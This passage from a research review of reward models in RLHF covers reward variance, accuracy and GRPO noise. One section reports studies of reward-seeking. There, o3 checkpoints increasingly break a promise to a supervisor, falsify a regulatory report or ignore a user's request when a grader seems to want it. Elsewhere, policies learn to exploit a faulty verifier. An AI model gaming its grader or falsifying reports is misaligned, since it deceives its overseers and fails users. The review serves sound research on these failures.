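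*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) later improved the method by averaging the weights of several reward models into a single one. A policy trained with it won 79.4 percent of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. But averaging still can't cancel a preference that all the models learned from the same annotators.

The ensemble results suggest that reward hacking involves both errors that differ between models and errors that models share. Errors that differ could come from limited data or chance in training, and coarse discrimination may account for some of them. Shared errors are stronger evidence for systematic error, because telling similar responses apart more finely would not necessarily change a common preference for lists.

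### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can find overrated responses by chance, but it can also learn to work out which responses will be overrated. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. A game-playing boat that learned to spin in circles to collect points was reward hacking, but it wasn't reward-seeking because it had no concept of a reward. A model that decides not to fake a test result because a grader might notice is reward-seeking, even though it isn't hacking.

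Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reward-seeking grows during training. They used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. A reward-seeker would follow the grader's preference in both conditions, while a model that ignored both sides would behave the same way in each.

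In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
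| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A similar gap appeared when the models could falsify a regulatory report. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The trend was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

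These failures involve clearly different responses, such as keeping a promise and breaking it. In another example from the same o3 run, a user asked for an odd number, but the model saw a note indicating that the grader rewarded even ones, so it gave an even number. A grader that made finer distinctions but had the same preference would have rewarded the even number just as much.

Models trained to cheat on tests also became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model. Training in reward hacking seems to encourage reward-seeking, although the two are different.

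The evidence for a general trend is weaker. All four o3 checkpoints came from a single run, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader rather than a preference model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on the amount or kind of training.

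### Why such traits spread

A trait can become more common even when the reward never mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, and ω the factor by which an update multiplies that response's probability. If the trait depends only on the text, the average level of the trait changes by

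ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of the two over the policy's current responses. Suppose a policy writes four responses equally often, and an update multiplies their probabilities by 1.3, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7. If the first two flatter the user and the others don't, the share of flattering responses rises from 50 to 60 percent. If the first and last are the flattering ones, the share stays at 50 percent.

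The equation has no term for the difference in quality between responses. A trait spreads if responses that have it gain probability, however much they differ in quality from the alternatives. Soubki and colleagues ran a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses each, and rewarded only quality. A separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated.

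Soubki and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint from another person, which was correct between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, so it reliably separated good answers from bad. They measured how strongly wrong hints influenced the model, and their estimates from the equation closely matched the changes they observed.

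This agreement is not very surprising, because the equation is true by definition and the experiment mostly checked that a limited sample could estimate it well. Calculating ω requires the updated model, so the equation can describe a change only after it has happened. It also doesn't explain why a trait and the reward are correlated.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) aims to identify the training pressures behind such changes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes these pressures quantitatively so that researchers can test what have so far been mostly qualitative arguments about misaligned traits.

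A simplified model in *Physics of RL* offers one reason why reward-seeking in particular might spread. Working out what the grader checks can help in many training tasks, while a skill that suits one task may be useless in another. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as narrower skills do, training on more varied tasks should favour it. *Physics of RL* presents this as a hypothesis and calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly does nothing to help a model that reasons about reward.

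### Whether resolution sets the timing

Someone who blames coarse resolution could accept all these examples and still argue that it explains why hacking so often comes late. A systematic error may be present from the start but have little effect while the policy's responses differ greatly in quality. As the policy improves and those differences shrink, the same error could begin to determine which response scores higher. Resolution would then determine when hacking begins, even if not what form it takes.

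This is plausible when the error is small. In the hedging experiment, policies got better at following instructions, then worse, as expected if a modest reward for hedging mattered most once many responses were correct. It is less convincing when the error exceeds every real difference in quality. The trick in the first table outscores the best ordinary response from the beginning, and it becomes common late because it is rare at first.

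If the reward model in that example were as coarse as possible, giving every ordinary response a score of 0.5, the trick would make up half of the policy's output when 1/β reached 6.1. With perfect resolution, this happens at 7.2. The trick takes over somewhat earlier with coarse resolution because good responses no longer compete with it, but perfect resolution doesn't prevent the takeover.

A direct test would keep the bias fixed, vary the reward model's resolution and record when quality peaks. The hedging experiment varied the bias instead, and the stronger preference for hedging did more damage. But the training data with more hedging pairs had a smaller share of pairs that taught correctness, so the reward model's ability to recognise correct answers may also have changed.

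## The view that clear differences matter more than fine ones

A reward model with no systematic errors could still fail to tell similar responses apart, but this might hardly matter for training. Touvron and colleagues took this position on Llama 2's reward models, writing that accuracy on the more distinct pairs "matters the most" for improving the chat model, though they offered no training experiment to support this. If two responses are nearly equal in quality, choosing the worse one does little harm. A reward model might help more by scoring good and bad responses far apart, because large reward gaps speed up learning.

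### The cost of errors on close pairs

The average loss per comparison at a given quality gap is the gap multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse response. At a gap of half a point, the unbiased judge with s = 2 picks the worse response 44 percent of the time but loses only 0.22 points on average. At a gap of 2.6 points, it errs 21 percent of the time and loses 0.56 points, more than at any other gap. At 5 points, it rarely errs, and the average loss falls to 0.38 points.

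Replacing this judge with one whose s is 1 would reduce the loss by 0.38 points per comparison at a gap of 2.6, but by only 0.03 at a gap of half a point. Finer discrimination therefore helps mainly when the gap is near the old threshold of 2.2 points, and does little for the closest pairs. This assumes the errors are unrelated. If they all favour longer responses, many small losses can add up during training.

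### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason to care about large reward gaps. They define the reward variance for a prompt as

Var(r) = average of (r(y) − r̄)²,

where y is a response drawn from the current policy and r̄ is the policy's average reward. It equals half the average squared reward gap between two independent responses. Responses that the policy almost never writes barely count, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

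Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when their variance is tiny. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four responses, and one reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a variance of 0.05. A second model scores them 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, which keeps the same order but has a variance of only 0.0005.

The second model teaches more slowly. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more probable. Raising the logit of response y changes the expected reward at the rate

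π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the response's probability. For the best of the four responses, this slope is 0.075 under the first reward model and 0.0075 under the second. Reinforcement learning follows these slopes, so at the same learning rate the policy starts out learning a tenth as fast.

Razin and colleagues prove that the slope can't grow quickly once training is under way. The time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to 1 / (average variance)^(1/3), where the variance is measured at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the gold reward and the proxy.

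They also prove that, for the simple kind of policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others and may rank nearly all the other pairs wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2 percent. This works only if the starting policy already writes the good response reasonably often.

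A compressed reward scale of this kind causes stalling rather than reward hacking. If better responses always score higher, quality keeps rising in the ideal solution, even if slowly.

Whether training stalls also depends on the method. GRPO rescales rewards, which would remove the difference between the two reward models above. For best-of-n sampling, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

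### Experiments with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, against seven rewards, all on a common scale. The first was the gold reward, which came from the public reward model ArmoRM. Five were proxies trained on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixes of training pairs from the starting policy and from UltraFeedback, a dataset of other models' responses. The last was a compressed version of the gold reward that ranked responses in the same order. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the policy's other attempts but does not divide by the standard deviation.

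| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% own pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% own pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% own pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, no own pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
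| Gold reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy could even raise the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two.

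The negative figure for accuracy is largely due to the compressed reward, which was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow. The five proxies can't separate the two explanations, because the ones with more variance were also more accurate on the policy's responses. The comparison with the uncompressed gold reward is better evidence, because that reward was not artificially flat.

The advantage of high variance also faded. With long enough training on a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Proxies that did well on UltraFeedback but badly on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. High variance therefore seems mostly to speed up early training, while accuracy on the policy's own responses affects how long training can safely continue.

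In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the gold reward most varied with the starting policy. The lowest-scoring one, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

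RM-Gemma-2B shows the weakness of using variance to measure how useful a reward model is for training. Variance rises when a reward model separates good responses from bad ones, but it also rises when the model gives equally good responses different scores, which Viswanathan and colleagues consider harmful. Skywork V1's scores for the Wimbledon champions, for example, vary a great deal.

### Errors that speed up learning

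Some of the same researchers later showed that confusing two levels of quality can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training and finds that a policy can get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose a policy writes a poor response 50 percent of the time, a mediocre one 45 percent of the time and an excellent one 5 percent of the time, with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.32. By the formula above, the slope is 0.126 for the mediocre response and only 0.034 for the excellent one, because the policy rarely writes excellent responses.

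If the reward model mistakenly gives the mediocre response 0 as well, the average falls to 0.05. The slope for the mediocre response becomes −0.023, and the slope for the excellent one rises to 0.048. A reward model that can't tell mediocre from poor would then train the policy better than one that can. For the same reason, Shang and colleagues warn that giving credit for partly correct answers can slow training if the policy produces them much more often than fully correct ones.

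They also prove that errors on very improbable responses have a negligible effect for a limited period of training. The longer that period, the rarer an overrated response has to be, exponentially so, which means an error can be harmless for most of a run and still have a large effect by the end. The result is therefore consistent with the example of the trick that only one response in 10,000 uses.

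Accuracy usually predicted training results better when Shang and colleagues counted harmful errors more heavily, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

### Accuracy and training results

If fine discrimination mattered a great deal, more accurate reward models should reliably produce better policies. RM-Bench reported a correlation of 0.55 between accuracy and policy performance, but this was based on only four reward models. Larger studies suggest that whether greater accuracy improves policies depends on how developers use the scores.

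A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts its performance in best-of-n sampling well. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from the same policy. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. Scores on the benchmark's Ties subset correlated less strongly with those results.

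In reinforcement learning, raising a reward model's accuracy beyond a moderate level brought little further benefit. *RewardBench 2* also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy using PPO with 17 of the reward models. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about 60. This supports the view that a reward model needs only to be good enough. However, the paper reports the best checkpoint from each run, which leaves out any decline after the peak. The better reward models might have sustained the gains for longer.

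Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Razin and colleagues would predict this if the mismatch lowered reward variance, but it could also have happened because the reward model scored unfamiliar text inaccurately.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found the same contrast in a more controlled setting. They made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. They measured success as the improvement from training on the proxy divided by the improvement from training on the gold reward. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO.

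### Reward models with the same accuracy

Wen and colleagues also noticed that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. They calculated that if a proxy differed from the gold reward only by random noise, its accuracy on random pairs would determine how much gold reward each point of proxy reward brings. Each point would bring half a point of gold reward at 75 percent accuracy and a quarter of a point at 67 percent.

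Several reward models did not fit this pattern. With one gold reward, best-of-n sampling caused almost no decline for any proxy. With another, nearly every proxy caused a clear decline, although the accuracies were similar. Some of these proxies must therefore have had errors other than random noise.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claiming that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models with PPO to answer factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many stages of its training, with accuracy ranging from 49 to 69 percent for relevance, 64 to 77 percent for factuality and 44 to 70 percent for completeness. The best policies came from reward models somewhere in the middle of these ranges.

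The evidence for the paradox is thin. The models that graded the finished policies were 70, 78 and 71 percent accurate, about the same as the most accurate reward models used in training, so their grades are weak evidence that those reward models did worse. The reward models' accuracy also varied with how long they had trained. For relevance and completeness, the most successful reward model's rewards varied more than those of the most accurate one, as Razin and colleagues might expect, but for factuality they varied less. Chen and colleagues did not score close pairs separately.

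### Which pairs predict the outcome

A more direct test of the value of fine discrimination is whether accuracy on close pairs predicts training results better than accuracy on other pairs does. Frick and colleagues collected suitable data for Preference Proxy Evaluations. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scored response and one at a random rank became a training pair for DPO, a direct alignment method. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained policies and some untrained models.

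The best policy's rating was 44 points above the worst one's, so it would win about 56 percent of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the model they had started from. Frick and colleagues report that these ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy on human preferences and a negative correlation with scores on the original RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues also published each reward model's accuracy on the subset of similar responses. The correlation with the policies' ratings, calculated from their published figures, is 0.71 for accuracy on all pairs and 0.70 for accuracy on similar pairs, so accuracy on similar responses predicted training results no better than overall accuracy did. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area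 where the reward model is weak.

Wen and colleagues ranked responses by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs were a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. The PPO result supports the view that clear differences matter, since top and middling responses are some distance apart, but it also supports the argument that the high-reward region matters most under heavy optimization.

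The strongest evidence against ignoring close pairs comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems, using best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 responses. They measured overoptimization as γ, the area between the gold and proxy reward curves divided by the area under the gold curve. They also compared 16 ways of building a benchmark. The table shows how well accuracy on benchmarks built in six of these ways predicted γ for one policy, where an r² of 1 would be perfect prediction.

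| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| Written by people | One from a random model | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models | 0.94 |

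The first row is the design that the original RewardBench uses for mathematics. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, so a reward model could often tell the two apart by length alone. Accuracy became far more informative once this length difference was removed. Tests on pairs that look obviously different can therefore be nearly useless for predicting overoptimization.

These pairs, however, differed clearly in quality and were close only in appearance, since one solution was right and the other wrong. The result fits the view of Touvron and colleagues if "distinct" refers to quality, and contradicts it only if the word refers to style. Wrong answers that all came from GPT-4o predicted γ much less well than answers from a variety of models, so similarity alone was not enough for a good prediction.

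The measure γ also doesn't isolate reward hacking, because it can be well above zero when quality never falls but rises more slowly than it should. Kim and colleagues found that γ predicted PPO results fairly well, with an r² above 0.7, but the benchmark designs that tracked γ most closely were not the ones that best predicted PPO results.

### How much weight the correlations can bear

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 90 combinations in the experiment by Wen and colleagues involve only ten reward models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent tests would. The contrast found by Kim and colleagues is large enough to hold despite the small sample. With 14 reward models, the interval for an r² of 0.03 runs from 0 to about 0.4, and the interval for 0.82 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9.

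Most of the test pairs were also off-policy, meaning they came from models other than the policy being trained. In the Pythia experiment, the proxy with the highest accuracy on such pairs had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own responses. But testing on the policy's own responses does not reliably fix the problem. When Wen and colleagues did so, the rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and for best-of-n it fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

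The training methods differ in how much overoptimization they allow. Frick and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of responses and warn that PPO may require different properties in a reward model. Wen and colleagues ran PPO with no KL penalty, while Chen and colleagues stopped training when the policy moved too far from its starting point. A reward model that looks good enough in a short or restricted run might fail in a longer or less restricted one.

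None of these five studies reports how accuracy varies with the size of the difference in quality between responses, measured independently. Frick and colleagues came closest with their subset of similar responses. The correlations show that overall accuracy does not reliably predict the results of reinforcement learning, but they do not show whether accuracy on small quality differences would predict them better.

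## What happens to the reward signal as responses become alike

Whether coarse resolution explains late reward hacking depends on what happens to the reward once the policy's responses to a prompt are better and more alike. The preference model might rank these responses less accurately than earlier ones, and the training algorithm might magnify its mistakes. Even if both happen, response quality could level off instead of falling. The four views differ on each of these points, which separate studies have tested.

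### Accuracy on the current policy's responses

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) tracked a fixed reward model's accuracy through training, mainly on artificial tasks with an exact gold reward. In Word Collector, the policy earns a point for each of 30 common words it fits into a 50-word response. In another task, it works through an arithmetic expression and loses points for each edit needed to correct its working.

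The reward model learned from 50,000 labelled pairs before the policy's training began. The policy then repeatedly generated two responses to a prompt, and a direct alignment method trained it towards whichever the reward model preferred. On most tasks, the reward model's accuracy on these pairs fell during training. At some points it was about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Labelling errors can't explain this, because the gold reward was exact. Singhal and colleagues left out pairs with equal gold rewards, but did not separate close pairs from distant ones.

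Accuracy stayed steady, and sometimes rose, when the reward model was periodically trained on gold labels for the policy's latest responses. The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test with a public reward model as the gold standard. Labelling the pairs with the smallest reward gaps generally worked about as well as labelling random pairs. If the reward model had mainly been unable to make fine distinctions, labelling the small-gap pairs should probably have helped more, although a small reward gap doesn't guarantee a small quality gap.

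Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem they call saturation in *It Takes Two*. They built ten reward models and ten starting policies of varying quality from Llama 2 7B, and ran reinforcement learning on the combinations. Better reward models and better starting policies improved the results up to a point, after which improving either one further didn't help. To find out why, they had people and their best reward model compare two policies' responses to 1,000 prompts. The reward model disagreed with people on 35 to 40 percent of the pairs, and training without the prompts that caused disagreement produced a better policy.

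This is weaker evidence of a decline, because the policies that wrote the responses had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. People also make mistakes. If they picked the better response 75 percent of the time, a reward model that picked it 70 percent of the time and made its mistakes independently of theirs would disagree with them on 40 percent of pairs.

More recent studies have mostly measured the spread of scores rather than their accuracy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* describes a run in which 27 to 32 percent of groups had identical rewards up to step 800, and 44 percent did at step 1,000. That run kept updating its rubrics, and the share with valid formatting fell from 99 percent at step 600 to 82 percent at step 1,000, which might explain some of the late ties. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed scorer's rewards fell within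 a narrower range as the policy changed.

Ties can also become more common when the reward is free of errors, as they did with the right-or-wrong rewards in *PAPO*. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports a similar trend in agents learning to operate phone apps.

### Smaller gaps and unfamiliar responses

A fall in accuracy has at least two possible causes. Suppose a response's reward is its quality plus irrelevant variation, or noise, and both are normally distributed. If σ is the standard deviation of quality among the policy's responses to a prompt, and τ is the standard deviation of the noise, the reward model ranks this share of pairs correctly:

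1/2 + arctan(σ/τ)/π.

The table shows what happens if the responses become more alike, or if they instead become unfamiliar to the reward model and its noise grows.

| | Spread of quality, σ | Noise, τ | Pairs ranked correctly | Just-noticeable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1.0 | 0.3 | 91% | 0.29 |
| Responses more alike | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69% | 0.29 |
| Responses unfamiliar | 1.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 1.43 |

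Accuracy falls to 69 percent whether the responses become more alike or become unfamiliar. When they become more alike, the reward model is still as sensitive to differences in quality as before, but when they become unfamiliar, it needs a quality gap five times as large to reach that accuracy. Only a measurement that accounts for the size of the gap can distinguish these cases, and Singhal and colleagues did not make one. The recovery with fresh labels doesn't show which problem occurred, because new labels, like Anthropic's weekly updates, could fix either one.

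Other studies support using fresh feedback, but the effects are small. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), a reward model learned from a policy's responses while the policy was also training. Freezing the policy lowered the reward model's average benchmark score from 77.3 to 76.5 with one policy and from 76.7 to 76.4 with another. In *EvoLM* (2026), the policy averaged 69.3 percent when it and the rubric generator were trained in alternation, and 68.3 percent when they were trained one after the other. However, training them one after the other produced rubrics that were more accurate on RewardBench 2.

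A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test can be worse to train with. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before answering with judges that answer directly, using creative writing as the task. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out labels, but training with the direct judges usually led to higher gold ratings. Some reasoning judges were also better sources of reward partway through their own training than at the end of it.

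*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* proposes an automatic method for finding the cause of ties. The method measures how similar a group's responses are in wording and meaning. It attributes a tie to the policy if the responses are alike and to the rubric if they differ, in which case it uses them to train a better rubric. But responses can differ and still be equally good. If a group of correct answers named different Wimbledon champions, the method would treat their tie as a failure of the rubric and reward new rubrics for separating them.

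Noise may also depend on quality. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 60 plans for group trips and made 55 versions of each that changed only the presentation, such as the order in which the plan discussed the travellers. Three AI judges scored every version. For groups of eight, scores varied more for medium and good plans (average variance 1.10) than for poor ones (0.25). For groups of two, they varied more for poor plans (0.86, against 0.59 for medium and good ones). Zheng and colleagues suggest that poor plans scored too near the bottom of the scale to vary much, so this is only weak evidence that good responses are harder to score.

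One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave identical scores to identical text, so all the variation in its scores came from the presentation, which a policy could learn to exploit.

### What GRPO does with nearly tied responses

In the example above, quality accounts for 92 percent of the variance in reward when the spread in quality is 1.0, but only 31 percent when it is 0.2. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which falls from 1.04 to 0.36 as the responses become more alike. After this division, the noise in the advantages has a standard deviation of 0.29 at the wider spread and 0.83 at the narrower one. Without the division, it would be 0.3 in both cases.

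Dividing all the rewards in a group by the same number preserves their order and the ratio of signal to noise within the group, but it makes nearly tied prompts count as much as prompts with clear differences. If half the prompts in a batch have a spread of 1.0 and half have a spread of 0.2, noise makes up 39 percent of the variance in the advantages with the division and 15 percent without it. The division also keeps updates from shrinking as responses become alike, so the policy keeps changing even when the reward provides little useful information.

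Two theoretical results describe the damage more precisely. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt has a lower limit that grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. In the example, the reward variance drops from 1.09 to 0.13, which raises this limit about eightfold if nothing else changes. Zheng and colleagues calculate how often GRPO will encourage a response that is one standard deviation better than its group's average. The probability is

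Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G)),

where SNR is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the noise, G is the number of responses in the group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For groups of eight, it is more than 99.9 percent at a spread of 1.0 and 76 percent at a spread of 0.2. In the second case, an update would discourage such a response about a quarter of the time.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a learned reward model and found that removing the division helped. The policy's overall win rate was higher, and its win rate on creative writing rose from 61.1 to 68.1 percent. Its responses were also slightly more varied, averaging 2.28 distinct answers per prompt instead of 2.08. But the untrained model averaged 5.28, so the division explains little of the lost variety. The experiment compared only finished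 policies, so it doesn't show whether the division causes quality to decline late in training.

Wang and colleagues blame these magnified differences for reward hacking in image generation. But the errors could steadily move the policy in a harmful direction only if they shared a pattern.

### Noise that slows learning and errors that reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a verifier, a program or model that marks each response right or wrong but sometimes makes mistakes. They found that the direction of learning depends on

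J = share of correct responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted.

If p is the share of the policy's responses that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ here the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards, then in their simplified model p changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)².

A verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct responses and 30 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. When half the policy's responses are correct, the policy learns half as fast with this verifier as with a perfect one, but in theory it eventually becomes just as accurate. If the verifier accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, J is zero and the policy makes no systematic progress. If it accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, the policy ends up producing mostly wrong responses. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter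 model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Recommendation data are a more natural test, because the source of the noise is known. When someone on Reddit asks for film suggestions, several people reply with different titles, and a standard training method rewards the policy's list for matching one reply picked at random. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found that the choice of reply accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the advantages. They instead rewarded titles that appeared in any of the replies. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the new method needed only 25 to 53 percent as many steps to reach the score that the standard method reached after 2,000 steps.

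The gap between the two methods narrowed when training continued until neither improved. The new method's final advantage was 0.14 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.83 for the 4-billion and 0.08 for the 9-billion, and only the 4-billion result was statistically significant. Even very noisy rewards had mostly just slowed training, as Rad and colleagues would predict, although the new method also changed which lists counted as good.

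Errors that a policy can exploit are far more damaging. In a GRPO experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the starting policy already wrote many wrong responses that the verifier accepted. Over 20 rounds of training, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. The same thing happened in all five repetitions.

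Judging by the published figures, the verifier accepted virtually every correct response. It also accepted 56 percent of the wrong ones at the start and over 99 percent at the end. J therefore fell from about 0.44 to almost zero but never became negative, so the simplified model would not have predicted a collapse. That model assumes the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong response. In the experiment, however, some wrong responses got the same reward as correct ones, and training made them more common, perhaps because a trick that works on many prompts is easier to learn than the correct answer to each.

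This complicates the argument that losing resolution can only make quality level off. The argument holds for the ideal solution under a KL penalty, where the share of correct responses would have risen to 44 percent as the policy dropped responses the verifier rejected. But actual training can favour whichever of two equally rewarded responses is easier to learn. The verifier was failing to tell right responses from wrong ones, which is a large difference in quality. The experiment therefore doesn't show that confusing responses of nearly equal quality would do similar harm.

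### A calibrated judge over 100 steps

A reward can stay accurate while a policy trains on it, at least for a while. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge with about 27 billion parameters that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. They averaged its outputs over both orders of the answer options and calibrated it on 1,024 labelled responses from other models, so that answers given a probability of 0.8 would be correct about 80 percent of the time. They then kept the calibration fixed.

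They trained Qwen3-1.7B with these probabilities as the reward, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Over 100 steps and 25,600 responses, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. If the policy had been hacking the reward, the reward should have risen above the accuracy. The policy's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, about the same as the 76.9 percent it reached with rewards from the answer key. With random rewards, it reached only 72.8 percent.

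When only one of the eight answers in a group was correct, the judge ranked it first just 59 percent of the time, yet this imperfect discrimination didn't lead to hacking within 100 steps. Leaving out the division may have helped. In 57 percent of groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so differences in reward within those groups didn't reflect differences in correctness. If eight correct answers get probabilities between 0.95 and 0.99, no advantage can exceed 0.04 without the division, but a typical advantage would be about 1 with it.

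It is less clear whether calibration made the difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy with a second judge, built on the same language model, whose verdicts were taken from the model's next-word probabilities. This judge's calibration error, the average difference between its probabilities and the share of answers that were correct, was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for the main judge. But its average reward also stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's accuracy throughout training, and the policy reached 75.5 percent accuracy, not significantly worse than the policy trained with the main judge.

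Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each condition once, only on mathematics, with a judge much larger than the policy. The main judge was overconfident on harder problems. When they trained on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. But the share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9 to 10 percent, so the policy didn't seem to be learning to exploit the overconfidence.

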